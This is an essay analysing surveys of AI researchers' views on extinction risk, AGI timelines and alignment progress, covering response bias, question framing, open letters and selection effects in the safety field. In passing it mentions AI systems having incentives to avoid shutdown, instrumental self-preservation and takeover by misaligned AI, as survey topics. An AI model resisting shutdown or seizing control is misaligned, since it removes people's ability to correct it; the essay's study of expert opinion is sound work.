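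AI Impacts gives the 2023 response rate as 15%. The survey got 2,778 replies from 20,000 people contacted, which is 14%, and the difference is presumably due to emails that never arrived. Grace cites Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% but suggested a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A more recent survey of AI researchers from University College London got 4%. AI Impacts did well by these standards, but its response rate doesn't show whether the 85% who didn't reply agree with the 15% who did.

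The organisers tried to limit how much people's opinions affected whether they replied. They wrote to each author individually and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. They announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid respondents. Grace mentions sending $50 each to about 2,000 people, or roughly $100,000 in all. Payment gives people who don't care about the topic a reason to take part.

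The invitation linked to earlier surveys and named the organisers' affiliations, which have ties to the AI safety community, so some recipients could have guessed more about the survey than they were told. But invitations with different logos and affiliations got similar response rates. In 2023, AI Impacts also invited authors from four new venues. Few of them would have taken the survey before, and their opinions were similar to those of authors from the original two venues.

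People could also have left when they saw the questions. Grace says about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, which would be roughly 490 people. They could have seen at most the first three pages, and extinction first came up on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. AI Impacts assigned most questions to a random fraction of respondents, so many questions in the published tables have only a few hundred answers, which can make it look as if many people quit partway. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it.

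AI Impacts then looked up public information about many who had not replied. According to Grace and colleagues, most groups responded at similar rates. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Because women were only about a tenth of those invited, this would reduce their share of respondents from 10% to 6.6%, which could shift a result by at most 3.4 points even if every woman held a view that no man did. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate. They expected advanced AI sooner and gave higher median chances of extinction or permanent disempowerment, so their lower response rate should have made the results slightly less alarming.

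These checks are good evidence that the sample has roughly the right mix of people by sex and education. The main worry is that people with different opinions replied at different rates, which is harder to check because researchers rarely give their opinion of extinction risk on their web pages.

### Do worried researchers answer more often?

In each wave, the median respondent has put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or more. Critics suspect that researchers who already worried about this were more eager to take part, and Grace thinks they probably were. People who work on AI safety often know about the survey, and a few wrote to check that interested colleagues had received an invitation.

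Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the survey's questions and declined to answer. He liked some of them but thought many took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that someone would eventually build machines that outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most people who answered were analysing the risk carefully.

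If many sceptics did the same, the results would be too gloomy. But others didn't respond for reasons that have little to do with AI risk. Mitchell ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't reply when strangers email to ask for more work. She suspects that this skews the respondents towards people who get less email, who tend to be more junior, and people who are keen to be heard. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because he felt the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction without specifying how it might happen. His answers are in the data even though he shares much of Dietterich's objection. Whether someone replied is therefore not a reliable guide to whether they accepted the premise of the questions.

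Grace's best reply to the charge that worried researchers were more likely to respond uses a question about how much thought respondents had previously given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who chose "very little" (for example, they couldn't remember thinking about it) or "a little" (it had come up in conversation a few times), the median probability of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey because they feel strongly about it, so this is strong evidence that a large turnout of committed worriers did not produce the 5% median.

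But the reply compares respondents only with other respondents. It leaves out researchers who had thought hard about AI risk, decided that it was nonsense and deleted the email, as well as those who had never thought about it and left because the questions looked silly. The reply would address their absence only if respondents who had thought little about the subject resembled the non-respondents, and Grace has no direct evidence of that. The reply also covers only the median. Two groups can share a median of 5%, a round number that many people choose, and still differ in how many people give 20% or 50%. Very worried respondents could therefore have raised the share who gave at least a 10% chance without moving the median.

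We can estimate how much response rates would have to differ for missing sceptics to change the headline median. Grace assumed that the few people who dropped out or skipped questions were all among the least worried, and the median stayed at 5%. For one set of questions, this implies that at least 55% of respondents answered 5% or more. If the share was exactly 55%, the median for everyone invited would fall below 5% once people who would answer 5% or more were more than about 1.2 times as likely to reply as the rest. That is not a large difference, but it would have to apply to everyone on either side of the 5% line, and someone who would say 5% is probably not much keener to take part than someone who would say 3%.

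Grace also mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents didn't take part because of their opinions. She doubts the figure is that high and says the effect would be small anyway. She is right about the effect, but only narrowly. Ten per cent of non-respondents is 8.5% of those invited. If all of them would have put the risk below 5%, and the other non-respondents were like the respondents, the share answering 5% or more would fall from 55% to just over 50%, barely enough to keep the median from falling below 5%.

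So the survey is good evidence that many AI researchers took extinction seriously in 2023, including many with no particular interest in it. Grace mainly uses the numbers to rebut what she says was a common assumption, that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction. A few hundred sincere answers would be enough to disprove that, however the rest of the field felt. The 5% figure is less reliable as an estimate of what the typical AI researcher believed. Comparisons between waves may be more reliable than either use of the numbers, because a bias that stays the same will largely cancel out.

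### The "more than half" of November 2026

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The survey's own report is hard to trace, and without it readers cannot check who was invited, the response rate or the exact wording of the question.

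Those details matter more for this result than for most, because the claim is about a majority. If 55% of respondents favoured slowing or stopping, but people with that view were one and a half times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be 45%, a minority. Bias that large would be unlikely if the organisers invited a list of authors and most of them replied, but it could easily arise if they posted a link on a forum where people discuss AI risk.

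"Slowing or stopping" also combines two quite different policies. A majority could consist almost entirely of people who want development to go a little slower, with hardly anyone wanting a halt. AE Studio's 2024 question about a pause combined its options in a similar way. Showing a trend requires asking the same question of the same kind of sample each time, and AE Studio asked only alignment researchers. The two results therefore don't show that opinion has spread from alignment researchers to AI researchers in general, although Sandle presents the new survey in roughly that way. For now, the November figure is best treated as a report that some group of AI researchers leaned towards slowing down.

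### Signatures without a denominator

Open letters can also attract many signatures. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI might soon automate AI research and that AI capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. According to the count on its website, 1,171 people signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

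The website doesn't say how many employees saw the statement or were eligible to sign, so we can't calculate what share of them signed. It would be 23% if there were 5,000 such employees and 2% if there were 50,000. It is also unclear whom to count, since Google and Meta employ many people whose work has nothing to do with frontier AI, and the signatories include a chief strategy officer as well as researchers.

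Unlike a survey, a petition records only people who agree. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, never seen the statement, worried about their jobs or thought it too weak, and we can't tell how many fall into each group. At least 1,171 people were willing to support the text by name, which probably takes more conviction than ticking a box anonymously. But some may have found it easier to sign, or harder to refuse, once their chief executive had signed.

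The signature count also depends on the date. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) gave it as 1,134 on 28 July, and Information Age later reported more than 1,250. This rise of about 10% doesn't show that support was growing, because a list of signatures gets longer as more people hear about it, even if nobody changes their mind.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would be needed to control the pace of AI development, because the world "may need the option to buy time". Someone could want that option and still oppose using it today. Some coverage suggested a broader request, such as Information Age's report that they had "begged the US government to slow down AI development". Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague, and vague wording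 makes it easier for people who disagree to sign the same text.

The comments that 76 of the signatories added show how widely they differ. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge about the "possible need" for coordination. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in "a deadly race" and must coordinate to slow down if it is to survive. Jan Leike also signed, six months after writing that alignment increasingly looks solvable. Someone can think a problem is solvable and still want more time to solve it, so the 1,171 signatories cannot all be assumed to think alignment research is going badly.

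## How much does the wording of a question change the answer?

Even if everyone on a well-chosen list replied, the wording of the questions would still affect their answers, which survey researchers call a framing effect. The cleanest way to measure this effect is to split respondents at random and give each group a different version of the question. The groups will be alike on average, so any large difference between their answers must come from the question. AI Impacts has included several of these experiments in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI.

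### Asking for a year or a probability

In 2023 AI Impacts asked survey respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It gave half of them three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach each one. It gave the other half three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and asked how likely it was that machines would be able to do this within each.

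Both versions collect three points on the same curve of probability over time, so people with settled views should give equivalent answers to either. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. Grace and colleagues report that the average reached 50% after 17 years among people who supplied years, but after 34 years among people who supplied probabilities. On average, then, the first group gave the milestone a better than even chance of being reached by 2043, twenty years ahead, while the second group gave it a less than even chance. The 2016 and 2022 surveys found a difference in the same direction.

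The paper doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps people without a settled view base their answers partly on the numbers in the question. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may assume that a sensible answer gives a low probability to the first and a high probability only to the last.

The published 50% date of 2047 comes from giving equal weight to the two wordings of the question, which separately produce dates of 2040 and 2057. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace and colleagues say they do not know whether one wording produces more accurate forecasts. They could find out only by comparing forecasts with events, and this event has not happened. Even when it does, its date will be weak evidence for either wording, because both curves spread their probability over decades. Equal weighting is a reasonable compromise, but no evidence favours 2047 over the other two dates.

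The change between surveys is easier to trust. The combined forecast was 37 years in 2022, and even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts was only 34 years.

### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts asked another random group a similar question about occupations instead of tasks. These 774 people estimated when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than for tasks.

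This is odd because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, or perhaps one complicated task. Machines that can do every task should therefore be able to do every occupation, so the second milestone should arrive no later than the first. Respondents also put the second milestone 75 years after the first in the 2016 survey and 104 years after it in the 2022 survey, so the 2023 result is not a fluke.

The 69-year difference between the forecasts can't be attributed to one word alone, because the two sets of questions differed in other ways. AI Impacts told only the tasks group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations group first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case may have made them more cautious about the rest.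 Based on their tests of the questions, Grace and colleagues also suspect that some people thought occupations included physical work but tasks did not. Others may have estimated when society would adopt the machines, although they were told to ignore adoption.

A third estimate comes from respondents' answers about how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. If progress continued at the same pace, the median area would reach that level in 19 years. That is close to the 24-year forecast for tasks and far from the 93-year forecast for occupations. But it only weakly supports the earlier date, because it relies on the same people's judgement and covers areas of AI research, not every kind of human work.

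### Four questions about extinction

AI Impacts also gave each respondent one of three questions about the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The results for 2023 were:

| Cause named in the question | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
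| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI systems is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second row should be no higher than the first. But it is higher on every measure, and in 2022 its median was also twice that of the first. With groups this size, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the 2023 means less than one time in a hundred. Naming a specific cause may make a disaster easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely. If so, a survey about alignment is particularly prone to this effect, because its questions have to describe a specific failure.

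Nearly all respondents also answered a fourth question, in which they divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts told them to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task. If that assumption had any effect, it should have raised the probability they gave to the worst outcome, but the mean was only 9%, presumably because dividing a fixed total among five outcomes leaves less for each.

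The survey's best-known figure, a median of 5%, stayed the same under most changes of wording, as long as people answered in percentages. When AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, it gave half of the respondents an extra example of such research, on reducing bias in AI models. The two groups' answers were statistically indistinguishable, and 70% of respondents overall wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

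### Percentages and odds

Changing the scale itself had a far larger effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament in which subject specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) estimated various risks to humanity. Ezra Karger and colleagues, who ran the tournament and reported on it in 2023, also surveyed 912 college graduates. The graduates' median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

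In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, many of them very low. For example, the lifetime chance of dying from lightning is 1 in 300,000, and the chance that a random newborn will become US president is 1 in 10 million. They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million. The median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2%, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, which is a factor of 600,000. The typical graduate rated extinction from AI as 6,000 times more likely than being killed by lightning when answering in percentages, but a hundred times less likely when answering in odds.

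The follow-up both showed people the examples and had them answer in a new format, and readers of the announcement disagreed about which change mattered more. One suggested separating the two by giving some people the rare events as percentages, and giving others odds with only commonplace examples, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, had not expected such a large effect but thought that specialists and superforecasters would be less susceptible. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still turn 5% into 1 in 12,000.

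Katja Grace responds to this result in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argues that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if those answers stood for tiny chances too. She adds that researchers have observed the effect only once, as far as she knows, and that nobody has shown the lower numbers to be more reliable. Finally, people who have thought a lot about the social impacts of advanced AI have probably come across other rare events, yet their estimates are similar or somewhat higher.

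A reader replied that people start from a feeling, such as "extremely unlikely but not impossible", and look for a number that sounds right, rather than rounding up a tiny number. Most percentages people see in daily life are between 1% and 99%, so 5% sounds very low, but 1 in 20 sounds alarmingly high next to odds in the millions. This answers Grace's first argument well, but it doesn't explain the people who said 50%. Her last argument is weaker than it looks, because people who find the risk plausible are more likely to keep thinking about it.

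The dispute also affects Grace's defence against non-response bias, which relied on the 5% median among people who had barely thought about the subject. Those people are the most likely to turn a vague feeling into a number. Their answers are good evidence that they don't dismiss the risk, but don't reliably show whether they put it at 5% or 0.5%.

### Naming one's greatest worry

A survey can also avoid asking for numbers. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for University College London (UCL). They argue that asking for the probability of a catastrophe hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. Their questionnaire included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only 3% of researchers gave an answer about existential risk.

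In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports that the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand. The most common topic was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). The alignment and control of AI came up in 4.0% of answers, and existential risk in 3.4%. The percentages for all headings add up to well over 100, so an answer could evidently count under more than one. This means that between 4.0% and 7.4% of researchers mentioned existential risk, alignment and control, or both.

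This result is consistent with the Expert Survey's 5% median, because UCL's 3% is the share of people who named extinction, while the 5% is the probability that a typical person gave it. If a hundred researchers all see a 5% chance of extinction and a 90% chance that AI will flood the world with misinformation, and all worry most about the likelier harm, none of them will name extinction, although their median is 5%. Someone else might put the chance of extinction at 1% and still name it, because nothing else would be as bad.

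Respondents to the Expert Survey also answered differently when they had a list to rate. AI Impacts showed 1,345 of them eleven scenarios, including one in which a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe. For every scenario, more than 30% said it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The spread of false information ranked highest, at 86%, so researchers in both surveys worried a great deal about misinformation. The results differ on the more speculative risks mainly because someone can be very concerned about several risks but can name only one as their greatest worry.

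The subtitle of Karanam's article, "Our survey suggests not", claims too much, because people can leave a risk out of a one-item answer and still be concerned about it. The surveys also categorized risks differently. Karanam counted a fear of the "eventual disempowerment of humans" separately from existential risk, whereas AI Impacts asked about extinction and permanent disempowerment together.

Still, the UCL result should make us cautious about how seriously people mean their 5%. Many people who sincerely believed their field had a one-in-twenty chance of ending humanity would surely mention it first. The two surveys reached different people, and UCL's response rate was only 4%, so we can't say how many respondents would give 5% and then name something else. But if many would, they may seldom think about that probability except when a survey asks for it.

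### The three-scenario dispute

A question can also be so complicated that people writing about the results lose track of what was asked. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presents forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy, whom the Forecasting Research Institute questions every month. In the first round, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher with occasional help. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer by itself.

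The institute then asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching" the general level of progress. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. When the institute published the results in November 2025, it said the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Within days, Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that the report had dropped the words "best matching". With only three options, someone who expected AI to stagnate would still have to choose "slow". Bouchard also thought that the slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress, and that offering it as the minimum might have raised everyone's expectations. A later, more fundamental complaint was that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A model that predicts a candidate will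 get 55% of the vote may give that candidate a 90% chance of winning.

titotal, a pseudonymous forum writer, worked through the difference with numbers, and the following example is a simplified version. Suppose an expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. This expert thinks that 85% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens, and that 20% will choose it even if it doesn't. The expected share is:

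0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

An expert who believes the chance of rapid progress is 23% should answer 35%. An answer of 23% would imply that the chance is only about 5%. The best answer also depends on how the institute scores the forecasts. It uses squared error, so the best answer is the average of the possible outcomes, 35%. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case.

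Few people will do this arithmetic during a long questionnaire, and the scenario question alone ran to three and a half pages. David Mathers, one of the forecasters who answered it, later said he had misread it as a question about the chance that each scenario would get the most votes, which differs from both the actual question and the published interpretation. If other panellists made similar mistakes, the 23% is an average of answers to different questions, and rewording the report cannot separate them.

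One of the report's authors agreed to restore "best matching" but defended most of the design. The question came with a note that reasonable people might disagree about the scenarios, and other questions in the survey allowed for much less progress. Some panellists had said the slow scenario had already come true, which suggests that people read the same description very differently. Karger pointed out that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario happened, so the institute could never score a direct question, but it can count the panel's votes. That is a good reason to include the question, but only alongside a direct one. As titotal observed, an answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel to recognise it, or from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random.

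By 2 December the institute had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the error didn't greatly affect the report's main findings. titotal accepted that an error in one of 18 questions didn't undermine the rest of the report, but noted that the institute had cited the result twice when announcing the survey. In a later round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panellists gave timelines for a rapid-progress scenario.

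### What does "on track" mean?

AE Studio's 2024 survey asked alignment researchers whether current research was "on track to solve alignment before we get to AGI". The statement is much shorter than the three scenarios, but it also combines several questions. To answer it, a respondent has to decide what would count as solving alignment, then estimate how quickly research will solve it and when AGI will arrive.

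Suppose two researchers agree about what a solution to alignment would look like, and both expect the field to find it in 2036. One expects AGI in 2033 and the other in 2047. The first will disagree with the statement that alignment will be solved before AGI, and the second will agree. Although they have the same opinion of alignment research, a reader of the results would count the first as a pessimist about the field and the second as an optimist.

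Researchers can also give the same answer when they disagree about how fast the research is going. One who expects a solution in 2030 and AGI in 2033 will agree with the statement, and so will one who expects a solution in 2045 and AGI in 2047, even though their dates for a solution are fifteen years apart. The answer shows only which of the two a respondent expects first.

Like Paul Christiano's estimate of takeover risk, opinion on the statement can change even when nothing in alignment research has. If the second of the original two researchers sees an impressive new model and moves their AGI date from 2047 to 2033, they will switch from agreeing to disagreeing. The Expert Survey's forecast for machines that can do every task shifted by a similar amount between 2022 and 2023, moving 13 years closer.

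The definition of AGI could also change the answer. Someone who expected a solution in 2060 and shared the Expert Survey's average forecasts would disagree with the statement if AGI meant machines that can do every task, but agree if it meant machines that can do every occupation. "Solve" can also mean different things. A researcher who shares Jan Leike's aim of building an AI system fit to take over alignment research may expect success years before a colleague who wants proof that a superintelligence is safe.

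Most researchers would give a range of dates rather than a single year, which makes "on track" ambiguous in another way. Some people would call a 60% chance that the solution will come first "on track", while others would want much better odds when the stakes are so high.

The expert panel shows how much it can help to state one of these assumptions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow and at 10% if progress is rapid by 2030. These estimates are consistent, because faster progress is a good reason to expect more danger. But if the institute had left the speed of progress out of the question, each expert would have assumed their own, and readers could not have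 told disagreement about danger from disagreement about speed. AE Studio's statement does not specify the speed of progress.

### When asking changes the opinion

Wording can change how people report their opinions, and a long enough conversation can change the opinions themselves. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences. Gates asked what they thought of the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Only 41% of the researchers had heard of AI alignment.

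When Gates's team contacted the researchers again five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Some had changed their position during the interview. Of the 30 people who said at some point that AGI would never happen, nine also gave an estimate of when it might. The team checked four of those nine conversations and found that the person gave the estimate after saying AGI would never happen.

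These figures are self-reported, and there was no comparison group of researchers who had not been interviewed. "A lasting effect" could also mean a shift in either direction. An hour of discussion with an informed interviewer is much more persuasive than a questionnaire, and alignment researchers, who think about these arguments for a living, probably have firmer views than Gates's interviewees did. A survey is most likely to influence people's views when it asks about something they have never considered, because they may form an opinion only as they answer. Panels that question the same experts every month may also influence their views, since later answers may partly reflect what the earlier questions made them think about.

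## How does the make-up of the field shape its opinion of itself?

Even if every alignment researcher answered a perfectly worded survey, the results could be a poor guide to how well the research is going. People usually enter the field because they already believe that the problem is serious and that research can help. They then share teachers, reading and employers, and some leave when they stop believing one of those two things. People who think AI is harmless, or that it is bound to kill everyone, may have views on alignment research but have little reason to join the field, so the survey would miss them.

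### A survey of summit attendees

The Summit on Existential Security is a small event for leading figures working on threats to humanity's survival. Its organisers surveyed attendees in February 2026, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Some of the 59 probably worked on policy or other risks rather than alignment.

| Question | Median | Mean | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
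| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% | 14–50% | 5–95% |
| Year by which there is a 50% chance of AGI | 2033 | 2034 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |

The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone had adopted it. Forty-eight respondents named a year by which they saw a 25% chance of AGI, and the median was 2030.

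None of the 59 summit respondents put the risk below 5%, the median answer among AI researchers in the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The least worried respondent was therefore about as worried as a typical AI researcher. The summit question also covered risks other than AI, but that can hardly explain why its median was five times as high. Pessimism doesn't seem to keep people out of the field, since nine of the 59 put the risk at 70% or more.

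Respondents also chose up to three areas, out of 14, that most needed significantly more resources. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15% of the 58 people who answered. The leading choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. The low ranking doesn't mean that attendees thought technical research was nearly finished, since someone might leave it out because it already has plenty of money, or because they doubt it can succeed in time without political action.

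Respondents rated whether work on each scenario should get more or fewer resources, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average was +0.78 for scenarios in which people use AI to seize power and −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into work on misaligned AI takeover, while those who expected it later leaned towards less.

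In memos for the event, attendees disagreed about how well alignment was going. Some thought developers had largely dealt with the worrying behaviour of models trained with reinforcement learning. Others thought current models were misaligned in ways that would be disastrous in more capable systems. The published results include no vote on this, so they don't show how many people took each side.

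### Invitations, memos and averages

One reader complained that the organisers had invited like-minded people and given them memos to read, and objected to presenting the result as agreement among leading thinkers. This critic guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The complaint about memos applies particularly to the +0.78 figure, because several widely read memos argued for more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power.

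The survey's organiser accepted that an event about existential risk selects for certain views, but thought the critic had exaggerated the influence of the memos. The organisers had recommended some memos at first, but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and some of the recommended ones did relatively badly. Many people had probably answered the survey before they read the memos or saw the full agenda, although the organiser didn't have complete data on this. The timing is a reasonable defence against the claim that the memos changed people's answers, and comparing early answers with late ones would test it. The votes are a weaker defence, because people invited for their views will also vote for memos that express those views.

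Another reader thought the organiser had missed the point about invitations. This reader listed five groups that worry about existential risk but disagree about what to do, including people around MIRI, Pause AI campaigners, academic machine-learning researchers and Anthropic's staff. An attendee judged that about half of these groups had been decently represented.

The same reader also objected to the averages because only a few people in each group do much to shape its thinking, and a gathering this large mixes their answers with those of people who have far less influence. They thought it more useful to know whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics of the consensus from each group. If most attendees take their views from a few people, an average mainly shows whose views have spread furthest.

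The organiser replied more generally that leading thinkers hold a wide range of views and that the write-up made this clear. Answers on risk did range widely, from 5% to 95%, but answers on AGI varied less, with half of the respondents giving dates within about five years of one another. One reader compared this with the 2023 Expert Survey, in which the middle half of answers about full automation ran from roughly 2045 to beyond 2120. Another pointed out that automating 90% of jobs is a more practical milestone than automating all of them, which would narrow the range. The definition and the choice of respondents probably both contributed to the narrower range.

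### How many independent opinions?

If many of the 59 took their dates from the same few forecasters, and those forecasters are five years too early, most of the 59 will be about five years too early as well. Averaging cancels errors only when they differ from person to person. If any two people's errors have an average correlation of ρ, the average of n people's estimates is only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

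effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If each person's error has variance σ², the variance of the average is σ²/n when the errors are independent, and σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n when each pair of errors has correlation ρ. For 59 people and a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 59/18.4, or about 3.

| Correlation between errors | Effective size, 59 people | Effective size, 1,000 people |
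|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3 |

The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration. We can't estimate the real figure from the survey, because an error that everyone shares shifts all the answers together and leaves the spread between them unchanged. Even a small correlation matters a great deal, because the effective sample size can't exceed 1/ρ (where ρ is the correlation) however many people take part. A survey with a correlation of 0.1 is therefore never worth more than ten independent opinions.

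The formula applies only when someone uses the answers as evidence about the world, for example about when AGI will arrive. When theSurvey is used as a record of what the respondents think, each of the 59 answers counts in full. Agreement is not in itself a sign of error, since people who have all read the same sound experiment should agree about it.

### Does knowledge lead to concern?

Alignment researchers might be more worried than other AI researchers because they know more about the problem. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience or graduate training in machine learning, about 10% of the 1,090 invited. About two thirds were academics and 9% were safety researchers. Respondents rated how well they knew technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI risk.

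Many respondents knew little about basic AI safety ideas. Only 21% knew a fair amount or more about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Respondents who knew more about such ideas were generally more concerned. For example, 41% of those less familiar with scalable oversight agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 15% of those who knew it well or fairly well.

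Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But people who are already worried about AI are also more likely to read about AI safety, which would produce the same pattern. Joining a community could also produce it, because newcomers pick up its vocabulary and worries together. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had come through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

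The link is also fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about machine-learning engineering than the others. A sceptic could use Field's reasoning to argue that concern comes from not knowing how these systems work.

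Field's survey included an experiment that could help separate cause from effect. Each person read one of four passages, chosen at random. Two were about the dangers of advanced AI, one warned mainly about other technologies, and one was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

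This is only weak evidence against the idea that knowledge changes minds. Each passage took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage, so only a large effect would have been detectable. Vael Gates's hour-long interviews seem to have been more persuasive, but Gates had no comparison group to confirm it.

Learning about alignment probably makes some people worry, while others probably learn about it because they are already worried. Field's data can't show how much each contributes to the field's concern. Researchers' concern after years of study is much more informative if the studying caused it, because it then partly reflects knowledge that outsiders lack.

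### Companies and universities

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at a frontier AI company, and nine were academics. The interviews covered AI systems that automate AI research, which matters to alignment because it affects how much time researchers have left.

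Twenty of the 25 researchers considered this one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed more about how AI would get there. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a fairly clear path, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas.

Part of the difference may come from what people at the companies have seen. One interviewee recalled many arguments that progress would stall, which then turned out to be false. But interviewees at the companies also said that "deep believers" often leave universities for the companies, which would produce the same difference in opinion even if nobody learned anything new after moving.

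Companies and universities also reward different opinions. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged them to discuss AI that improves itself. One said that people at universities, by contrast, feared losing funding if they raised the subject, and another interviewee said that academics who did so might be dismissed as crackpots. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, in which people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. Of these explanations, only direct experience of progress gives outsiders a reason to trust company researchers more than academics.

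The sample can't show how common these attitudes are. Ten of the 25 interviewees came through professional contacts or other interviewees' recommendations, although the team asked for people who might disagree.

### Who leaves the field

People also leave because of their opinions. Suppose a field has 100 researchers and 40 of them say that alignment is on track. Twenty of those 40 decide that they are no longer needed and go to work on something else. In the next survey, 20 of the remaining 80 say that alignment is on track, so the share has fallen from 40% to 25% even though nobody has changed their mind. If 20 of the other 60 had left instead, the share would have risen to 50%.

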